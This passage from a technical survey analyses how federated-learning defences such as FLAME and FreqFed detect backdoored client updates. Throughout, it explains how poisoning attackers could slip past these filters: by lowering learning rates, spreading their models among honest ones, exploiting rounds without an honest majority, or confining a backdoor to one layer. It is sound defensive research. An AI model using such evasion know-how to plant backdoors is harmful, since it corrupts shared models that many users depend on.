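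FreqFed has a clearer advantage against attacks that try to ruin the model. In this comparison, 49% of the clients were malicious and the iid rate was 0.7. Some attacks assigned wrong labels to the training data, while others maximised the model's error but kept the model within a certain distance of honest ones. Each cell gives the main-task accuracy in percent, first for the wrong-label attacks and then for the maximised-error attacks. EMNIST contains handwritten letters as well as digits.

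| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.3 | 98.6 | 81.4 |
| Attack, no defence | 35.8 / 10.0 | 50.8 / 44.5 | 13.4 / 4.9 |
| FoolsGold | 48.9 / 64.5 | 52.1 / 56.2 | 55.1 / 44.3 |
| DeepSight | 63.7 / 54.8 | 64.5 / 70.9 | 59.3 / 56.7 |
| FLAME | 65.4 / 68.7 | 64.1 / 69.3 | 61.1 / 54.1 |
| FreqFed | 77.1 / 77.1 | 97.8 / 98.3 | 81.2 / 81.3 |

FreqFed comes within a point of the accuracy without an attack in all six cases, and FLAME is between 8 and 34 points behind it. The gap may come from the methods' rules about cluster size rather than from the transform. With 100 clients, 51 would be honest, and FLAME accepts no cluster smaller than 51. If one honest model is further from the other honest models than the attackers are, the honest cluster stops at 50, and the next larger cluster includes malicious models. FreqFed's looser majority rule lets it keep a cluster of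 50 or 45 honest models and reject everyone else, though the same rule is a weakness when honest clients split into small groups.

Huang and Yang tested FreqFed with 200 clients, 40 of them malicious with 30% poisoned data, and picked ten clients at random in each round. FreqFed did much better than a competing detector that combines several distance measures, but whenever FreqFed selected a cluster with many attackers, backdoor accuracy rose sharply in the following round.

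Fereidooni and colleagues do not report running FreqFed's clustering on the untransformed weights, which would show how much of its performance comes from the DCT. They also do not report shuffling the weights before the transform, which would show whether the order of the weights matters.

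## How the learning rate changes the angle

With a larger learning rate, a malicious client moves further towards its own goal, which makes its update longer. FLAME and FreqFed look for differences in direction, so the extra length alone does not make a backdoored update easier to flag. Whether the direction also changes depends on how many steps a client takes and on whether the rate rises for the malicious clients, the honest clients or all of them.

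Honest clients can be treated as sharing one learning rate, because the server chooses the training settings and honest clients have good reason to keep to them. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) let every client draw its settings at random, and training failed in four of six experiments, with main-task accuracy below 25%. A malicious client, however, can use any learning rate.

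### One gradient step

Suppose that each client computes one gradient g and takes one step, so that its update is U = −ηg. For two clients with rates η and η′,

$$\cos(U, U') = \frac{\eta\eta'\, g \cdot g'}{\eta\|g\|\;\eta'\|g'\|} = \cos(g, g')$$

Both rates cancel. After a single step, update cosine is the same whoever raises the rate and by however much.

Weight cosine, which compares whole models, does depend on the rate. If both clients use the rate η, the distance is approximately

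$$1 - \cos(W, W') \approx \frac{\eta^2\,\|g_\perp - g'_\perp\|^2}{2\,\|G\|^2}$$

where the symbol ⊥ again means that only the part at a right angle to G counts. Doubling everybody's rate therefore makes the distance about four times as large. This doesn't help the filter, though, because the distances between honest clients also become four times as large, and HDBSCAN depends only on the ratios between distances. The one possible benefit is numerical: larger distances lose less to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic.

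The signal-and-noise model shows what happens when only some clients raise their rate. With S = 1, B = 1 and N = 0.1, the squared distances between updates are:

| Whose rate is five times higher | Honest–honest | Honest–malicious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| The malicious clients' | 0.2 | 43.6 | 218 |
| The honest clients' | 5.0 | 19.6 | 3.9 |
| Everybody's | 5.0 | 30.0 | 6 |

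The update cosine between an honest and a malicious client is 0.66 in every row. But a filter on whole models would find the attacker much more easily if only the attacker raised its learning rate, and somewhat less easily if only the honest clients raised theirs.

When the honest clients have very different data (N = 10), raising their learning rate can hide the attacker altogether. The squared distance is then 500 between two honest updates but 277 between an honest and a malicious one, because the malicious update is so short that it lies near the centre of the honest group.

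### Several steps on a quadratic loss

Clients usually take many steps per round, and the gradient changes along the way. The simplest example is a quadratic loss, which has the form ½c(x − x*)² in each coordinate. Here x* is the optimum, and the curvature c measures how steeply the loss rises around it. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the optimum by 1 − ηc. A coordinate that starts at distance d has therefore moved, after K steps, by

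$$\left(1 - (1 - \eta c)^K\right) d$$

Take K = 10 and two coordinates. The main task has c = 1 and d = 1, and the backdoor has c = 0.1 and d = 2. An honest client moves only along the main coordinate, while a malicious client moves along both. If everybody uses the same rate, the malicious client's update and its cosine with the honest one are:

| η | Main movement | Backdoor movement | Cosine |
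|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.020 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.651 | 0.191 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.803 | 0.78 |

The angle grows from about 12 to 39 degrees as the learning rate rises. At the lowest rate, both coordinates move only a little, each in proportion to c × d, so the update moves further in the steep main direction. At the highest rate, the main coordinate has reached its optimum and stopped, while the backdoor coordinate is still moving.

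Now swap the curvatures, so that the main task has c = 0.1 and d = 1 and the backdoor has c = 1 and d = 0.5:

| η | Main movement | Backdoor movement | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.326 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.401 | 0.500 | 0.63 |

Here the backdoor coordinate converges first and the main coordinate follows, so increasing the learning rate reduces the angle between the malicious and honest updates from 78 to 51 degrees.

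In this example the cosines depend only on the malicious client's learning rate, because the honest update lies along the main coordinate whatever the honest client's rate. Real training involves many ordinary directions, and there a difference in rate can produce an angle by itself. If the ordinary task has a steep direction (c = 1) and a flat one (c = 0.1), both with d = 1, then after ten steps two honest clients with identical data but rates of 0.01 and 0.5 have updates 16 degrees apart. An attacker whose rate is higher or lower than everybody else's may therefore stand out for that reason alone.

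### When the angle grows

In the quadratic example, a larger learning rate increases the angle exactly when the backdoor direction is flatter than the main one, provided that the rate is common, there is more than one step and ηc is below 1 in both coordinates. The distances d affect the size of the angle but not whether it grows with the rate. If the two curvatures are equal, the rate does not affect the direction.

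It is unclear how often this condition holds in a neural network. If little of a client's data is poisoned, the backdoor has little weight in its loss, so the backdoor direction is flat, as the condition requires. But a patch of pixels in a fixed place is a simple pattern, and a network may well learn it faster than the difference between cats and dogs. The stage of training probably matters too. Late in training, the global model has already learned the steep ordinary directions, so honest clients mostly have flat ones left to learn. A new backdoor can then easily be steeper than those, in which case a larger learning rate would make it harder to detect.

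Even a growing angle does not guarantee easier detection, because the angles between honest clients can grow as well. Suppose that in the first example every client, honest or malicious, also has a private direction due to its own data, with the same c = 0.1 and d = 2 as the backdoor. The cosine distances are then:

| η | Honest–honest | Honest–malicious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 1.46 |
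| 0.5 | 0.392 | 0.485 | 1.24 |

At the higher learning rate, the malicious client is at a much larger angle to the honest ones, but it stands out less relative to the angles among honest clients, which makes it harder for HDBSCAN to separate. A larger rate therefore helps detection only if the backdoor direction is flatter than the main one and the honest clients' own differences grow more slowly than the backdoor. The second condition is most plausible when clients hold similar data.

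Noise from random batches also weakens the claim. Once a coordinate has reached its optimum, further steps only make it jitter around that point, and the squared size of the jitter grows roughly in proportion to the learning rate.

### Epochs, batch size, momentum and poisoned data

When ηc is small, (1 − ηc)^K is close to e^(−ηKc), so the direction of the update depends on ηK, the product of the learning rate and the number of steps. A client with n examples, batches of size B and E epochs takes about En/B steps. Doubling the epochs or halving the batch size should therefore turn the update about as much as doubling the learning rate, apart from the extra noise of small batches.

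Momentum adds a fraction μ of the previous step to each new one. If the gradient stays the same, the steps grow towards 1/(1 − μ) times their normal size, which is ten times for the common value of 0.9. Momentum should therefore affect the angle much as a larger learning rate does. The effect is weaker when a client takes only a few steps per round, because the steps have little time to grow.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute large angles to many local epochs or much poisoned data. The quadratic example supports the claim about epochs only when the backdoor is flatter, the same condition as before. In that case, at η = 0.1, going from 10 to 40 steps lowers the cosine from 0.96 to 0.83. When the curvatures are swapped, the same increase in steps raises the cosine from 0.28 to 0.56.

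If a share p of the data carries the backdoor, a natural choice is to multiply the backdoor's curvature by p and the main task's by 1 − p. More poisoned data then speeds up the backdoor and slows down the main task, whichever is flatter. For example, if both curvatures are 1 before this weighting, d is 1 for the main task and 2 for the backdoor, and η = 0.1, then raising p from 10% to 50% lowers the cosine after ten steps from 0.95 to 0.45.

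### A small rate weakens the backdoor

Where the backdoor is flatter, an attacker could keep the angle small by choosing a low learning rate, but this would weaken the backdoor. In the first quadratic example, the malicious update moves 0.020 towards the backdoor at η = 0.01 and 0.803 at η = 0.5, about 40 times as far.

An attacker can make up for weak updates by taking part in more rounds. Suppose that malicious clients make up a fifth of the average in every round, and that honest training does not undo their progress. The global model then covers half the distance to the backdoor in about eight rounds at η = 0.5, and in about 350 rounds at η = 0.01. The low rate works only if the attacker can stay in the training that long and honest training does not remove the backdoor in the meantime. Honest training usually erodes a backdoor to some extent, so there may be a rate below which the attack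 never succeeds.

FLAME relies on this trade-off. Nguyen and colleagues use it to explain why the complete defence stopped lightly poisoned models that the filter had missed. They argue that tuning malicious updates to resemble honest ones reduced their impact, and the noise averaged out the remaining effect.

However, the noise shrinks with the learning rate, because FLAME sets it in proportion to the median length of the updates. A rate ten times lower gives roughly ten times less noise per round. If the attack lasts ten times as many rounds, the movement towards the backdoor adds up to the same total, but independent noise grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the total noise is about a third of what it was at the higher rate. Unless honest training undoes the difference, FLAME protects less well against a longer attack at a lower learning rate.

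### FLAME at low learning rates

Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the learning rate. In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) tested its effect more directly by comparing seven existing defences, including FLAME, under different training settings on CIFAR-10. They divided fully mixed data among 50 clients, picked half of the clients in each round, and gave the attacker control of 20% of all clients. Each malicious client's poisoned images amounted to 1.25% of its clean ones, or about a dozen if each client had 1,000 images.

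They first varied the rate, the batch size and the number of epochs without any defence. They looked for settings in which main-task accuracy was at least 80% and backdoor accuracy at least 85%, and found ten. The table sorts them by ηK, calculated for 1,000 images per client:

| Rate | Batch size | Epochs | ηK | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 128 | 2 | 0.16 | 89.7% |
| 0.025 | 256 | 2 | 0.20 | 91.3% |
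| 0.01 | 64 | 2 | 0.31 | 93.9% |
| 0.05 | 256 | 2 | 0.39 | 95.8% |
| 0.025 | 128 | 2 | 0.39 | 92.9% |
| 0.01 | 128 | 5 | 0.39 | 86.6% |
| 0.01 | 256 | 10 | 0.39 | 85.6% |
| 0.025 | 256 | 5 | 0.49 | 94.8% |
| 0.05 | 128 | 2 | 0.78 | 96.5% |
| 0.1 | 256 | 2 | 0.78 | 91.1% |

All ten settings involve little training per round. A rate of 0.1 with batches of 64 and 20 epochs would give an ηK of 31, forty times the highest value in the table. A high rate can still be dangerous if the client takes few steps, as in the last row. Among these settings, the backdoor is weakest on average at the lowest rate, which is consistent with the trade-off between angle and strength.

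Syros and colleagues attribute the pattern to the size of the updates. Low rates and few epochs change the parameters little, so malicious updates stay close to honest ones. With 10 or 20 epochs, each local model adapts more closely to its own data, and they think averaging then dilutes the backdoor. At high rates, training becomes unstable, which harms both the main task and the backdoor.

When Syros and colleagues added the defences, FLAME worked reasonably well in some of the ten settings but failed against attacks that exploited low learning rates. This is the strongest evidence that a larger rate helps the defence, at least when every client's rate rises. It fits the first quadratic example, since so little poisoned data should make the backdoor direction flat. But they measured how often the backdoor worked under the complete defence, not the angles between updates. The filter may have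 missed more attackers at low rates, the noise may have been too weak, or both.

They also complain that the FLAME paper gives hardly any detail about how clients train. If the learning rate determines whether FLAME works, its reported success depends on settings that readers can't fully reconstruct.

No published work seems to measure FreqFed at different learning rates. The single-step result applies to it too, because the discrete cosine transform is linear, so the learning rate scales every coefficient of an update equally and cancels from the cosine. Over several steps, the effect of the learning rate would also depend on how much of the backdoor and of honest training ends up in the low frequencies.

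### How attack papers set the honest clients' rate

Training settings vary widely across papers on backdoors. Lachnit and Karame found 182 papers on attacks and defences in federated learning from leading conferences between 2019 and 2024. They kept the 15 that propose a new backdoor attack on a classification task and publish their code.

For honest clients, 12 of the 15 papers use two local epochs and 13 use a momentum of 0.9. The learning rate varies more across papers. Constant values range from 0.001 to 0.1, and several papers change the rate during training. Malicious clients train for between 1 and 15 epochs.

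In five of the papers, the attacker uses a lower learning rate than the honest clients, half the honest rate in four and a twentieth in the fifth. In three of the five, the attacker compensates by training for 6 or 15 epochs instead of two. Most published attacks therefore do not use a high learning rate that would reveal the attacker.

The honest clients' learning rate can strongly affect how well an attack works. A3FL, an attack from one of the 15 papers, adjusts its trigger so that honest training has trouble removing the backdoor. In the original experiments, the honest rate dropped abruptly to 0.002 when the attack began. Lachnit and Karame repeated the attack with a constant honest rate of 0.02 and changed nothing else. Backdoor accuracy after the attack fell by about 42%. The 50%-lifespan (the number of rounds after the attack until backdoor accuracy exceeds 50% for the last time)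 fell by up to 79%, and main-task accuracy fell by up to 9.7%.

The malicious clients trained at a learning rate of 0.002 in both the original experiment and the repeat, while the honest clients' rate rose from 0.002 to 0.02. Raising the honest clients' rate made their updates longer relative to the malicious ones, which is enough to weaken the attack even without a change in angle.

### Raising the honest rate against an attacker who adapts

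Lachnit and Karame analyse this balance through the ratio β of the malicious to the honest learning rate. If a share α of the clients is malicious, the average gives the honest update a weight of 1 − α and the malicious update a weight of α. If the two gradients have the same length and opposite directions, the global model moves in the attacker's direction after one step when αβ > 1 − α. With 10% malicious clients, β would have to be above 9.

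They then simulated a small network that classifies points in a square by which coordinate is larger, with a backdoor that mislabels one region. Raising the honest clients' learning rate made the attack less successful. Raising the malicious clients' rate, β, helped the attacker at first, but the benefit levelled off. The quadratic example suggests that this happens because a malicious client that trains stably moves no further than its own optimum, however high its rate.

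The paper gives two explanations, neither of which involves detection. Larger honest updates count for more in the average, and large steps favour networks that generalise well and are harder to mislead. The first explanation is incomplete, because at a fixed β the malicious updates grow along with the honest ones.

In the main experiments, ten of 100 clients took part in each round, and 10% of all clients were malicious. The attacks ran for 200 rounds on a nearly converged CIFAR-10 model. The three attacks besides A3FL were Chameleon, which makes poisoned images resemble the target class inside the network; DarkFed, which trains on synthetic data; and FCBA, which gives different clients different parts of the trigger. The table shows how far the highest backdoor accuracy fell, in percentage points, when the honest clients changed one setting. The attacker could respond by choosing the best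 of several values for the same setting.

| Honest clients' setting | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Epochs from 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Batch size from 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | – |
| Momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 |

The table has no batch-size figure for FCBA because FCBA multiplies its updates, and some combinations of batch sizes made training collapse. Every change in the table increases movement per round and weakens the attacks. Raising the momentum to 0.99 lowered main-task accuracy by up to 24.8 points, while a learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same main-task accuracy as 0.05. In a regression over all the experiments, the learning rate and the number of epochs had significant effects on backdoor accuracy during the attack, but momentum and batch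 size did not.

These measurements come from plain averaging, so the improvement is not due to any filter. Lachnit and Karame also tested the defences Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and FoolsGold. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several models, and Bulyan combines a selection like Krum's with a median-like average. They recommend a rate of 0.15, ten epochs and batches of 32 for honest clients, and they let the attacker search for its own best settings in response. Only FoolsGold uses cosine similarity, so the results are at most indirect evidence about FLAME and FreqFed.

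FoolsGold made almost no difference against A3FL at the original settings, where backdoor accuracy was 95.0% with it and 95.6% without. At the recommended settings, backdoor accuracy was 72.8% with FoolsGold and about 85% without, so the defence seems to have helped. Against Chameleon, FoolsGold made a difference of less than one percentage point at either setting. Backdoor accuracy fell from about 72% at the original settings to 12% at the recommended ones, both with FoolsGold and with no defence.

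More training per round makes honest clients' updates less similar, which helps FoolsGold but makes it harder for FLAME's filter to find the honest group, so even the A3FL result does not carry over to FLAME. Some filters did worse at the recommended settings against an attacker who adapted. Backdoor accuracy rose from 15.7% to 57.4% for A3FL under Krum, and from 9.5% to 27.3% for Chameleon under Bulyan. The attacker had changed its settings too, so the honest clients' settings may not be the cause. Still, a server's operator cannot assume that raising the learning rate to weaken backdoors will also make the filter work better.

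## Honest clients that differ, and rounds without an honest majority

Honest updates differ more when clients train longer locally or hold different data. When the updates have little similarity, they no longer form the dense group that FLAME and FreqFed look for. Both defences also need an honest majority in every round. A round can lack one even when the attacker controls well under half of all clients, because the server usually trains with only some clients in each round.

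### When honest updates barely agree

In the signal-and-noise model, let the shared signal and the backdoor part be equally strong (S = B = 1) and the private noise much stronger (N = 9). The expected cosine is then 0.100 between two honest clients, 0.095 between an honest and a malicious one, and 0.182 between two malicious ones. The angles corresponding to the first two cosines differ by about a quarter of a degree.

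Even this small gap exists only if all honest clients are equally noisy. An honest client with N = 11 has a cosine of 0.091 with the other honest clients, so it looks more suspicious than an attacker with N = 9.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, separate the two sources of private noise, random batches and the clients' data, for servers that replace the plain average with a robust rule, such as a median. In their analysis, the lasting error that malicious clients can cause grows with

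$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2$$

where σ² is the variance due to random batches, K the number of local steps, and ζ² the spread of the honest clients' gradients due to their data. More and smaller steps reduce the first term, because each update then averages over more batches, but not the second. The analysis does not cover clustering by angle, but N should behave similarly: a server can reduce batch noise through the training settings, while the differences between the clients' data remain.

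Suppose 100 clients take part, 30 of them malicious. With N = 9, HDBSCAN links the malicious models first, at a distance of 0.818, then the honest ones at 0.900, and finally the two groups at 0.905. FLAME accepts no group smaller than 51, so the candidates are the 70 honest models and all 100. The simple stability measure from the seven-client example gives:

| N | Honest–honest distance | Honest–malicious distance | Stability of the 70 | Stability of all 100 |
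|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.342 | 565 | 292 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.4 | 110 |

With similar clients, FLAME picks the honest group. With dissimilar ones it accepts everybody, including all 30 attackers.

An implementation could choose the tightest majority instead. That would select the 70 honest models here, but it can fail when some honest clients are noisier than others. Suppose only 45 honest models are closer to one another than to the attackers. The 30 malicious models, which are already linked to one another, then join those 45 all at once, before there is an honest majority. The accepted group has 45 honest and 30 malicious models, so the malicious share rises from 30% to 40%.

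FreqFed keeps the largest cluster, whether or not it contains a majority of the clients. In this example it would probably find one cluster of 70 and one of 30, and correctly keep the 70. This looser rule is an advantage as long as the honest clients stay in one cluster.

They may not, because clients with the same kind of data resemble one another. Suppose there are ten classes of images and each client holds only one. Each class has seven honest and three malicious clients, and five of the nine units of N are common to all clients with the same class. The cosines become:

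| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest clients | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| An honest and a malicious client | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Two malicious clients | 0.64 | 0.18 |

The clusters now follow the classes instead of separating attackers from honest clients. FreqFed would probably keep one group of ten, three of them malicious, and train on a single class in that round. In FLAME, no class comes near the 51 models needed for a majority. The classes first merge through their malicious members, which share the backdoor, so the first cluster to reach a majority contains both honest and malicious models.

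If the attackers all send nearly the same model instead, they form a group of 30, while each honest group has seven clients. FreqFed would then keep only the attackers' models.

### What FLAME and FreqFed did with non-IID data

Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of each client's CIFAR-10 images that came from one class, and attacked with constrain-and-scale. FLAME's filter let no poisoned models through when the data was well mixed, but failed to detect them when it was very non-IID. Backdoor accuracy still stayed at 0% throughout, and main-task accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.9% when 60% of a client's images came from one class to 91.0% when all of them did. FLAME also stopped an attack with rare images at every value of the Dirichlet parameter they tried.

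They credit the noise and argue that FLAME used a higher σ because the filter had missed some poisoned models. But FLAME sets σ from the median length of all updates, whether or not the filter accepts them, so the filter's misses can't raise σ. A more likely reason is that honest updates are longer when the clients' data differ. Clipping may have contributed as much as the noise, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

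The test also covers only one round, with a global model close to convergence. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this limits the damage to main-task accuracy. Testing a single round also limits the attacker. If the filter accepts everyone and a fifth of the clients are malicious, clipping ensures that they move the global model by at most a fifth of the median update length in that round. These changes could add up over many rounds, which the experiment does not test.

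Fereidooni and colleagues report better results for their filter, FreqFed. Against the constrain-and-scale attack on CIFAR-10, it distinguished poisoned models from honest ones even when each client had images of only one class. Under an attack meant to ruin the model, main-task accuracy with such data was about 75%, close to the 77% they measured with better-mixed data. A server that kept only the models from clients with one class in each round would hardly reach 75%, so FreqFed must have avoided the failure in the ten-class example.

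FreqFed was also tested against an attack in which malicious clients submit the same model or slightly altered copies of it. Each client held CIFAR-10 images of a single class, and training started from either a random model or a pre-trained one. Without a defence, backdoor accuracy was 60.6% when 10% of the clients were malicious, 81.0% at 20%, and 100% from 30% upwards. With FreqFed, it was zero at every share tested, up to 49%, with either starting model.

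When 49% of the models are poisoned, FreqFed can succeed only if nearly all the honest models end up in one cluster. Fereidooni and colleagues report that they did, and suggest that honest models move in the same direction because they are all trained for the same objective, while poisoned models have to learn something new. This is the first premise again, and it is not obvious that it holds when each client has only one class. A client with only ships can reduce its error by answering "ship" to everything, which is the opposite of what a client with only frogs needs.

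The strength of the attack may explain the result better. If FreqFed compares whole models, its filter depends approximately on the squared distance between updates. In the model with N = 9, this is 18 between honest clients and 19 between an honest and a malicious one. With a backdoor part ten times as long (B = 100), the second squared distance becomes 118, and the honest clients look like one group by comparison. Identical malicious models are also easy to recognise as a separate cluster. An attacker who spread its models out between the honest ones would test the filter harder, as the random poisoned data rates did in the FLAME experiments.

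FreqFed describes FLAME's filter as "mainly practical" when data are IID. The two papers share authors, who had no obvious reason to understate the older filter's performance. But FreqFed also clusters models by cosine distance and rejects those outside the chosen cluster, so the same objection applies unless low frequencies separate attackers from honest clients better. Neither paper tests both filters alone at the same degree of non-IID data, and their attacks and cluster-size rules differ. FreqFed's success is therefore weak evidence that its transform solves the problem of non-IID data.

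FLAME's failure is easier to generalise because it is consistent with the signal-and-noise model and with work on other defences. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) states that clients with different data often send contradicting updates. *FedBAP* (2025) reports that most of the defences it compared performed much worse as data became less evenly mixed across clients. Syros and colleagues found that every defence they tested on non-IID CIFAR-10 data struggled, including their own.

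*BoBa* (2024) proposes using each client's gradients to estimate which classes are in its data, grouping clients with similar data, and looking for attackers within each group. This restores the first premise but makes the third harder to meet, since each group now needs its own honest majority. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server splits the clients at random into ten groups of ten, each group has about a 4% chance of a malicious majority. The risk is higher if the attacker chooses data that put its clients into the same group.

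### Why the limit is one half or less

Nguyen and colleagues raised the malicious share from 25% to 60% on images, network traffic and Reddit posts. FLAME removed the backdoor only below 50%. Above it, the majority cluster consists mostly of poisoned models. On the image data the filter still rejected some poisoned models above 50%, which they explain by non-IID data making those models differ from one another, but it accepted most of them. (Elsewhere they describe the CIFAR-10 clients as having random images, so it is unclear how mixed the data were in this test.)

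Fereidooni and colleagues found the same limit for FreqFed on image, text, traffic, speech and graph data. When at least 50% of the models are poisoned, they can form the largest cluster.

A better clustering algorithm could not remove this limit. Suppose half the clients train for one goal and half for another. The server receives the same models whichever half is malicious, so no rule that uses only the models can make the right choice in both cases.

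When honest clients differ, the limit can be below one half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure the differences with two constants, g and h, such that

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla \ell_i - \nabla \ell_H\|^2 \le g^2 + h^2\,\|\nabla \ell_H\|^2$$

Here H is the set of honest clients, $\nabla \ell_i$ the gradient of client i, and $\nabla \ell_H$ the average honest gradient. The constant h describes how much the disagreement grows with the length of the average gradient. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a model close to the honest clients' optimum unless the malicious share is below

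$$\frac{1}{2 + h^2}$$

This is one half for h = 0 but only a quarter for h² = 2.

Their proof uses three groups of clients. With ten clients, for example, three have an error that rises steeply as the model moves away from a point z, three have one that rises just as steeply away from 0, and four have an error that is almost flat. Three clients are malicious, but the server cannot tell whether they are the group at z or the group at 0. If the group at 0 is malicious, the honest optimum is close to z, and otherwise it is 0. Seven clients are honest in both cases, but four of them have almost the same error wherever the model ends up, so they don't help the server identify the malicious group.

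Experiments with simple classifiers for handwritten digits are consistent with this. Ten honest clients each had images of a single digit, and one to nine malicious clients sent reversed gradients. All four robust averaging rules that Allouah and colleagues tried failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, which here means four or more attackers.

The theorem concerns finding the honest optimum in the worst case, and the experiments did not include FLAME, FreqFed or a backdoor. FreqFed can therefore still succeed against particular attacks with a malicious share of 49% and disjoint data. But the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds against every attack, for any malicious share below one half and any data.

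### A minority of clients can be the majority in a round

The server usually picks a round's clients at random, so the malicious share changes from round to round. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten, the probability of picking exactly m malicious clients is

$$P(m) = \frac{\binom{30}{m}\binom{70}{10-m}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

Summing this probability for m from 6 to 10 gives a 3.9% chance that most of the clients in a round are malicious. Over 100 rounds, the probability of at least one malicious majority is 1 − 0.961¹⁰⁰, or 98%. In another 10.0% of rounds, exactly five of the ten clients are malicious. About 14 rounds in 100 therefore have no honest majority, although 70% of all clients are honest.

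Picking more clients reduces the risk quickly:

| Clients per round | Malicious majority in one round | At least once in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9% | 98% |
| 20 | 0.85% | 57% |
| 30 | 0.12% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

The 2024 paper by Allouah and colleagues gives a general formula for how many clients are enough. For a malicious share q of the population, T rounds and a required probability p of having no malicious majority in any of them, the server should pick at least

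$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln\frac{4T}{1-p}}{D(\tfrac12, q)} \right\rceil + 2$$

clients per round, or all of them if the result exceeds the population. D(½, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a share of one half is from q:

$$D(\tfrac12, q) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1}{2q} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1}{2(1-q)}$$

For 100 rounds and p = 99%, this gives 23 clients if 10% of the population is malicious, 124 if 30% is, and 522 if 40% is. With ten times as many rounds, the figure for 30% rises only to 150. The formula is cautious. For a population of 100 with 30 malicious clients, it calls for using all 100, although the table shows that 50 would be enough. In an experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, a robust averaging rule failed over 500 rounds when the server picked fewer than 30 clients, whereas the formula gives 57.

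In a round with six attackers out of ten, all three parts of FLAME can fail. The six malicious models are enough to form a majority cluster. If all six malicious updates are longer than the honest ones, they also determine the median length, which FLAME uses as its clipping bound. The noise grows in proportion to that bound, so it does not become larger relative to the lengthened updates. FreqFed has only a filter, so if it selects the malicious cluster, the new global model is the average of the malicious models and the backdoor can be complete after one round.

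A round with a malicious majority may have occurred in the experiment by Huang and Yang where backdoor accuracy under FreqFed jumped after some rounds. Their set-up should produce one about every 200 rounds.

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME with a set of clients that changed each round and found that the backdoor never survived a round. Only 25 of their 100 clients were malicious, and at least 60 clients took part in each round, so the malicious share could never exceed 42%. The test therefore included no rounds without an honest majority.

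The calculation also assumes that honest and malicious clients are equally available. Phones are often offline, while an attacker can keep its clients connected. If all 30 malicious clients are available but only half of the 70 honest ones are, 46% of the available clients are malicious. With ten clients per round, malicious clients are then the majority in 27% of rounds.

### Honest clients that the filter rejects

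A filter that rejects honest models can turn a malicious minority into a majority, even when the server has picked enough clients. The malicious share of accepted models rises whenever the filter rejects a larger fraction of the honest models than of the malicious ones, which is likely when honest clients differ and attackers resemble one another.

In FLAME's experiment with random poisoned data rates, the filter alone rejected only honest models. The reported rates imply that it accepted all 80 malicious models but only about 40 of the 120 honest ones, which raised the malicious share from 40% of submitted models to 67% of accepted ones. With clipping and noise added, the rates imply that the average included about 75 malicious and 37 honest models. Backdoor accuracy was still 0%, so in this experiment clipping and noise stopped the backdoor even though most accepted models were malicious.

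FLAME limits the number of false alarms because the server always accepts more than half of the models, while FreqFed has no such limit. Even with FLAME, up to 49 of 100 honest clients could have their models rejected in a round without any attack.

A filter that rejects a model because the client's data are rare will tend to reject the same client repeatedly, since a client's data usually change little between rounds. A hospital with unusual patients, for example, could take part in every round without influencing the shared model. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that robust rules may discard minority perspectives in this way, and describe a trade-off between inclusivity and robustness.

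Main-task accuracy is a poor measure of the harm from rejecting honest updates. In FLAME's non-IID test, the global model had nearly converged and had already learned every class, so rejecting the updates from one class's clients for one round could do little damage. Over a whole training run, the model might never learn a rare class if the filter keeps rejecting updates from the clients that hold it. But if that class makes up 1% of the test inputs, main-task accuracy falls by at most one percentage point.

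## Backdoors that barely change the direction of an update

A malicious update can pass the filter in FLAME or FreqFed if it points in nearly the same direction as the honest updates, even when the honest clients hold similar data and have a clear majority. This can happen when the backdoor part of the update is small, or when it sits in a few parameters that hardly affect the angle between two whole models.

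### When the turn is too small to find

In the signal-and-noise model with moderate private noise and a weak backdoor (S = 1, N = 0.5, B = 0.05), the expected cosine is 1/1.5 = 0.667 between two honest clients and 1/√(1.5 × 1.55) = 0.656 between an honest and a malicious client. The corresponding angles are 48.2 and 49.0 degrees.

The server cannot attribute this difference to a backdoor, because a malicious client's B and N affect the honest–malicious cosine only through their sum. An honest client with N = 0.55 and no backdoor has the same cosine of 0.656 with the other honest clients. Its private noise is only a tenth stronger than theirs, which slightly unusual photographs could explain.

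Clustering does not help either. Suppose 30 of 100 clients are malicious. On the simple stability measure used earlier, the 70 honest models score 6.6 and the group of all 100 scores 290, so FLAME accepts everyone. For the honest group to score higher, B would have to exceed about 17 if the filter compares updates, or about 1.4 if it compares whole models. These thresholds are rough because real clients do not all lie at equal distances, but they are consistent with FLAME's stated aim of removing only strong backdoors.

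### A change confined to one layer

The cosine of two updates is a weighted sum of the cosines within each layer l:

$$\cos(U, U') = \sum_l \frac{\|U_l\|\,\|U'_l\|}{\|U\|\,\|U'\|}\,\cos(U_l, U'_l)$$

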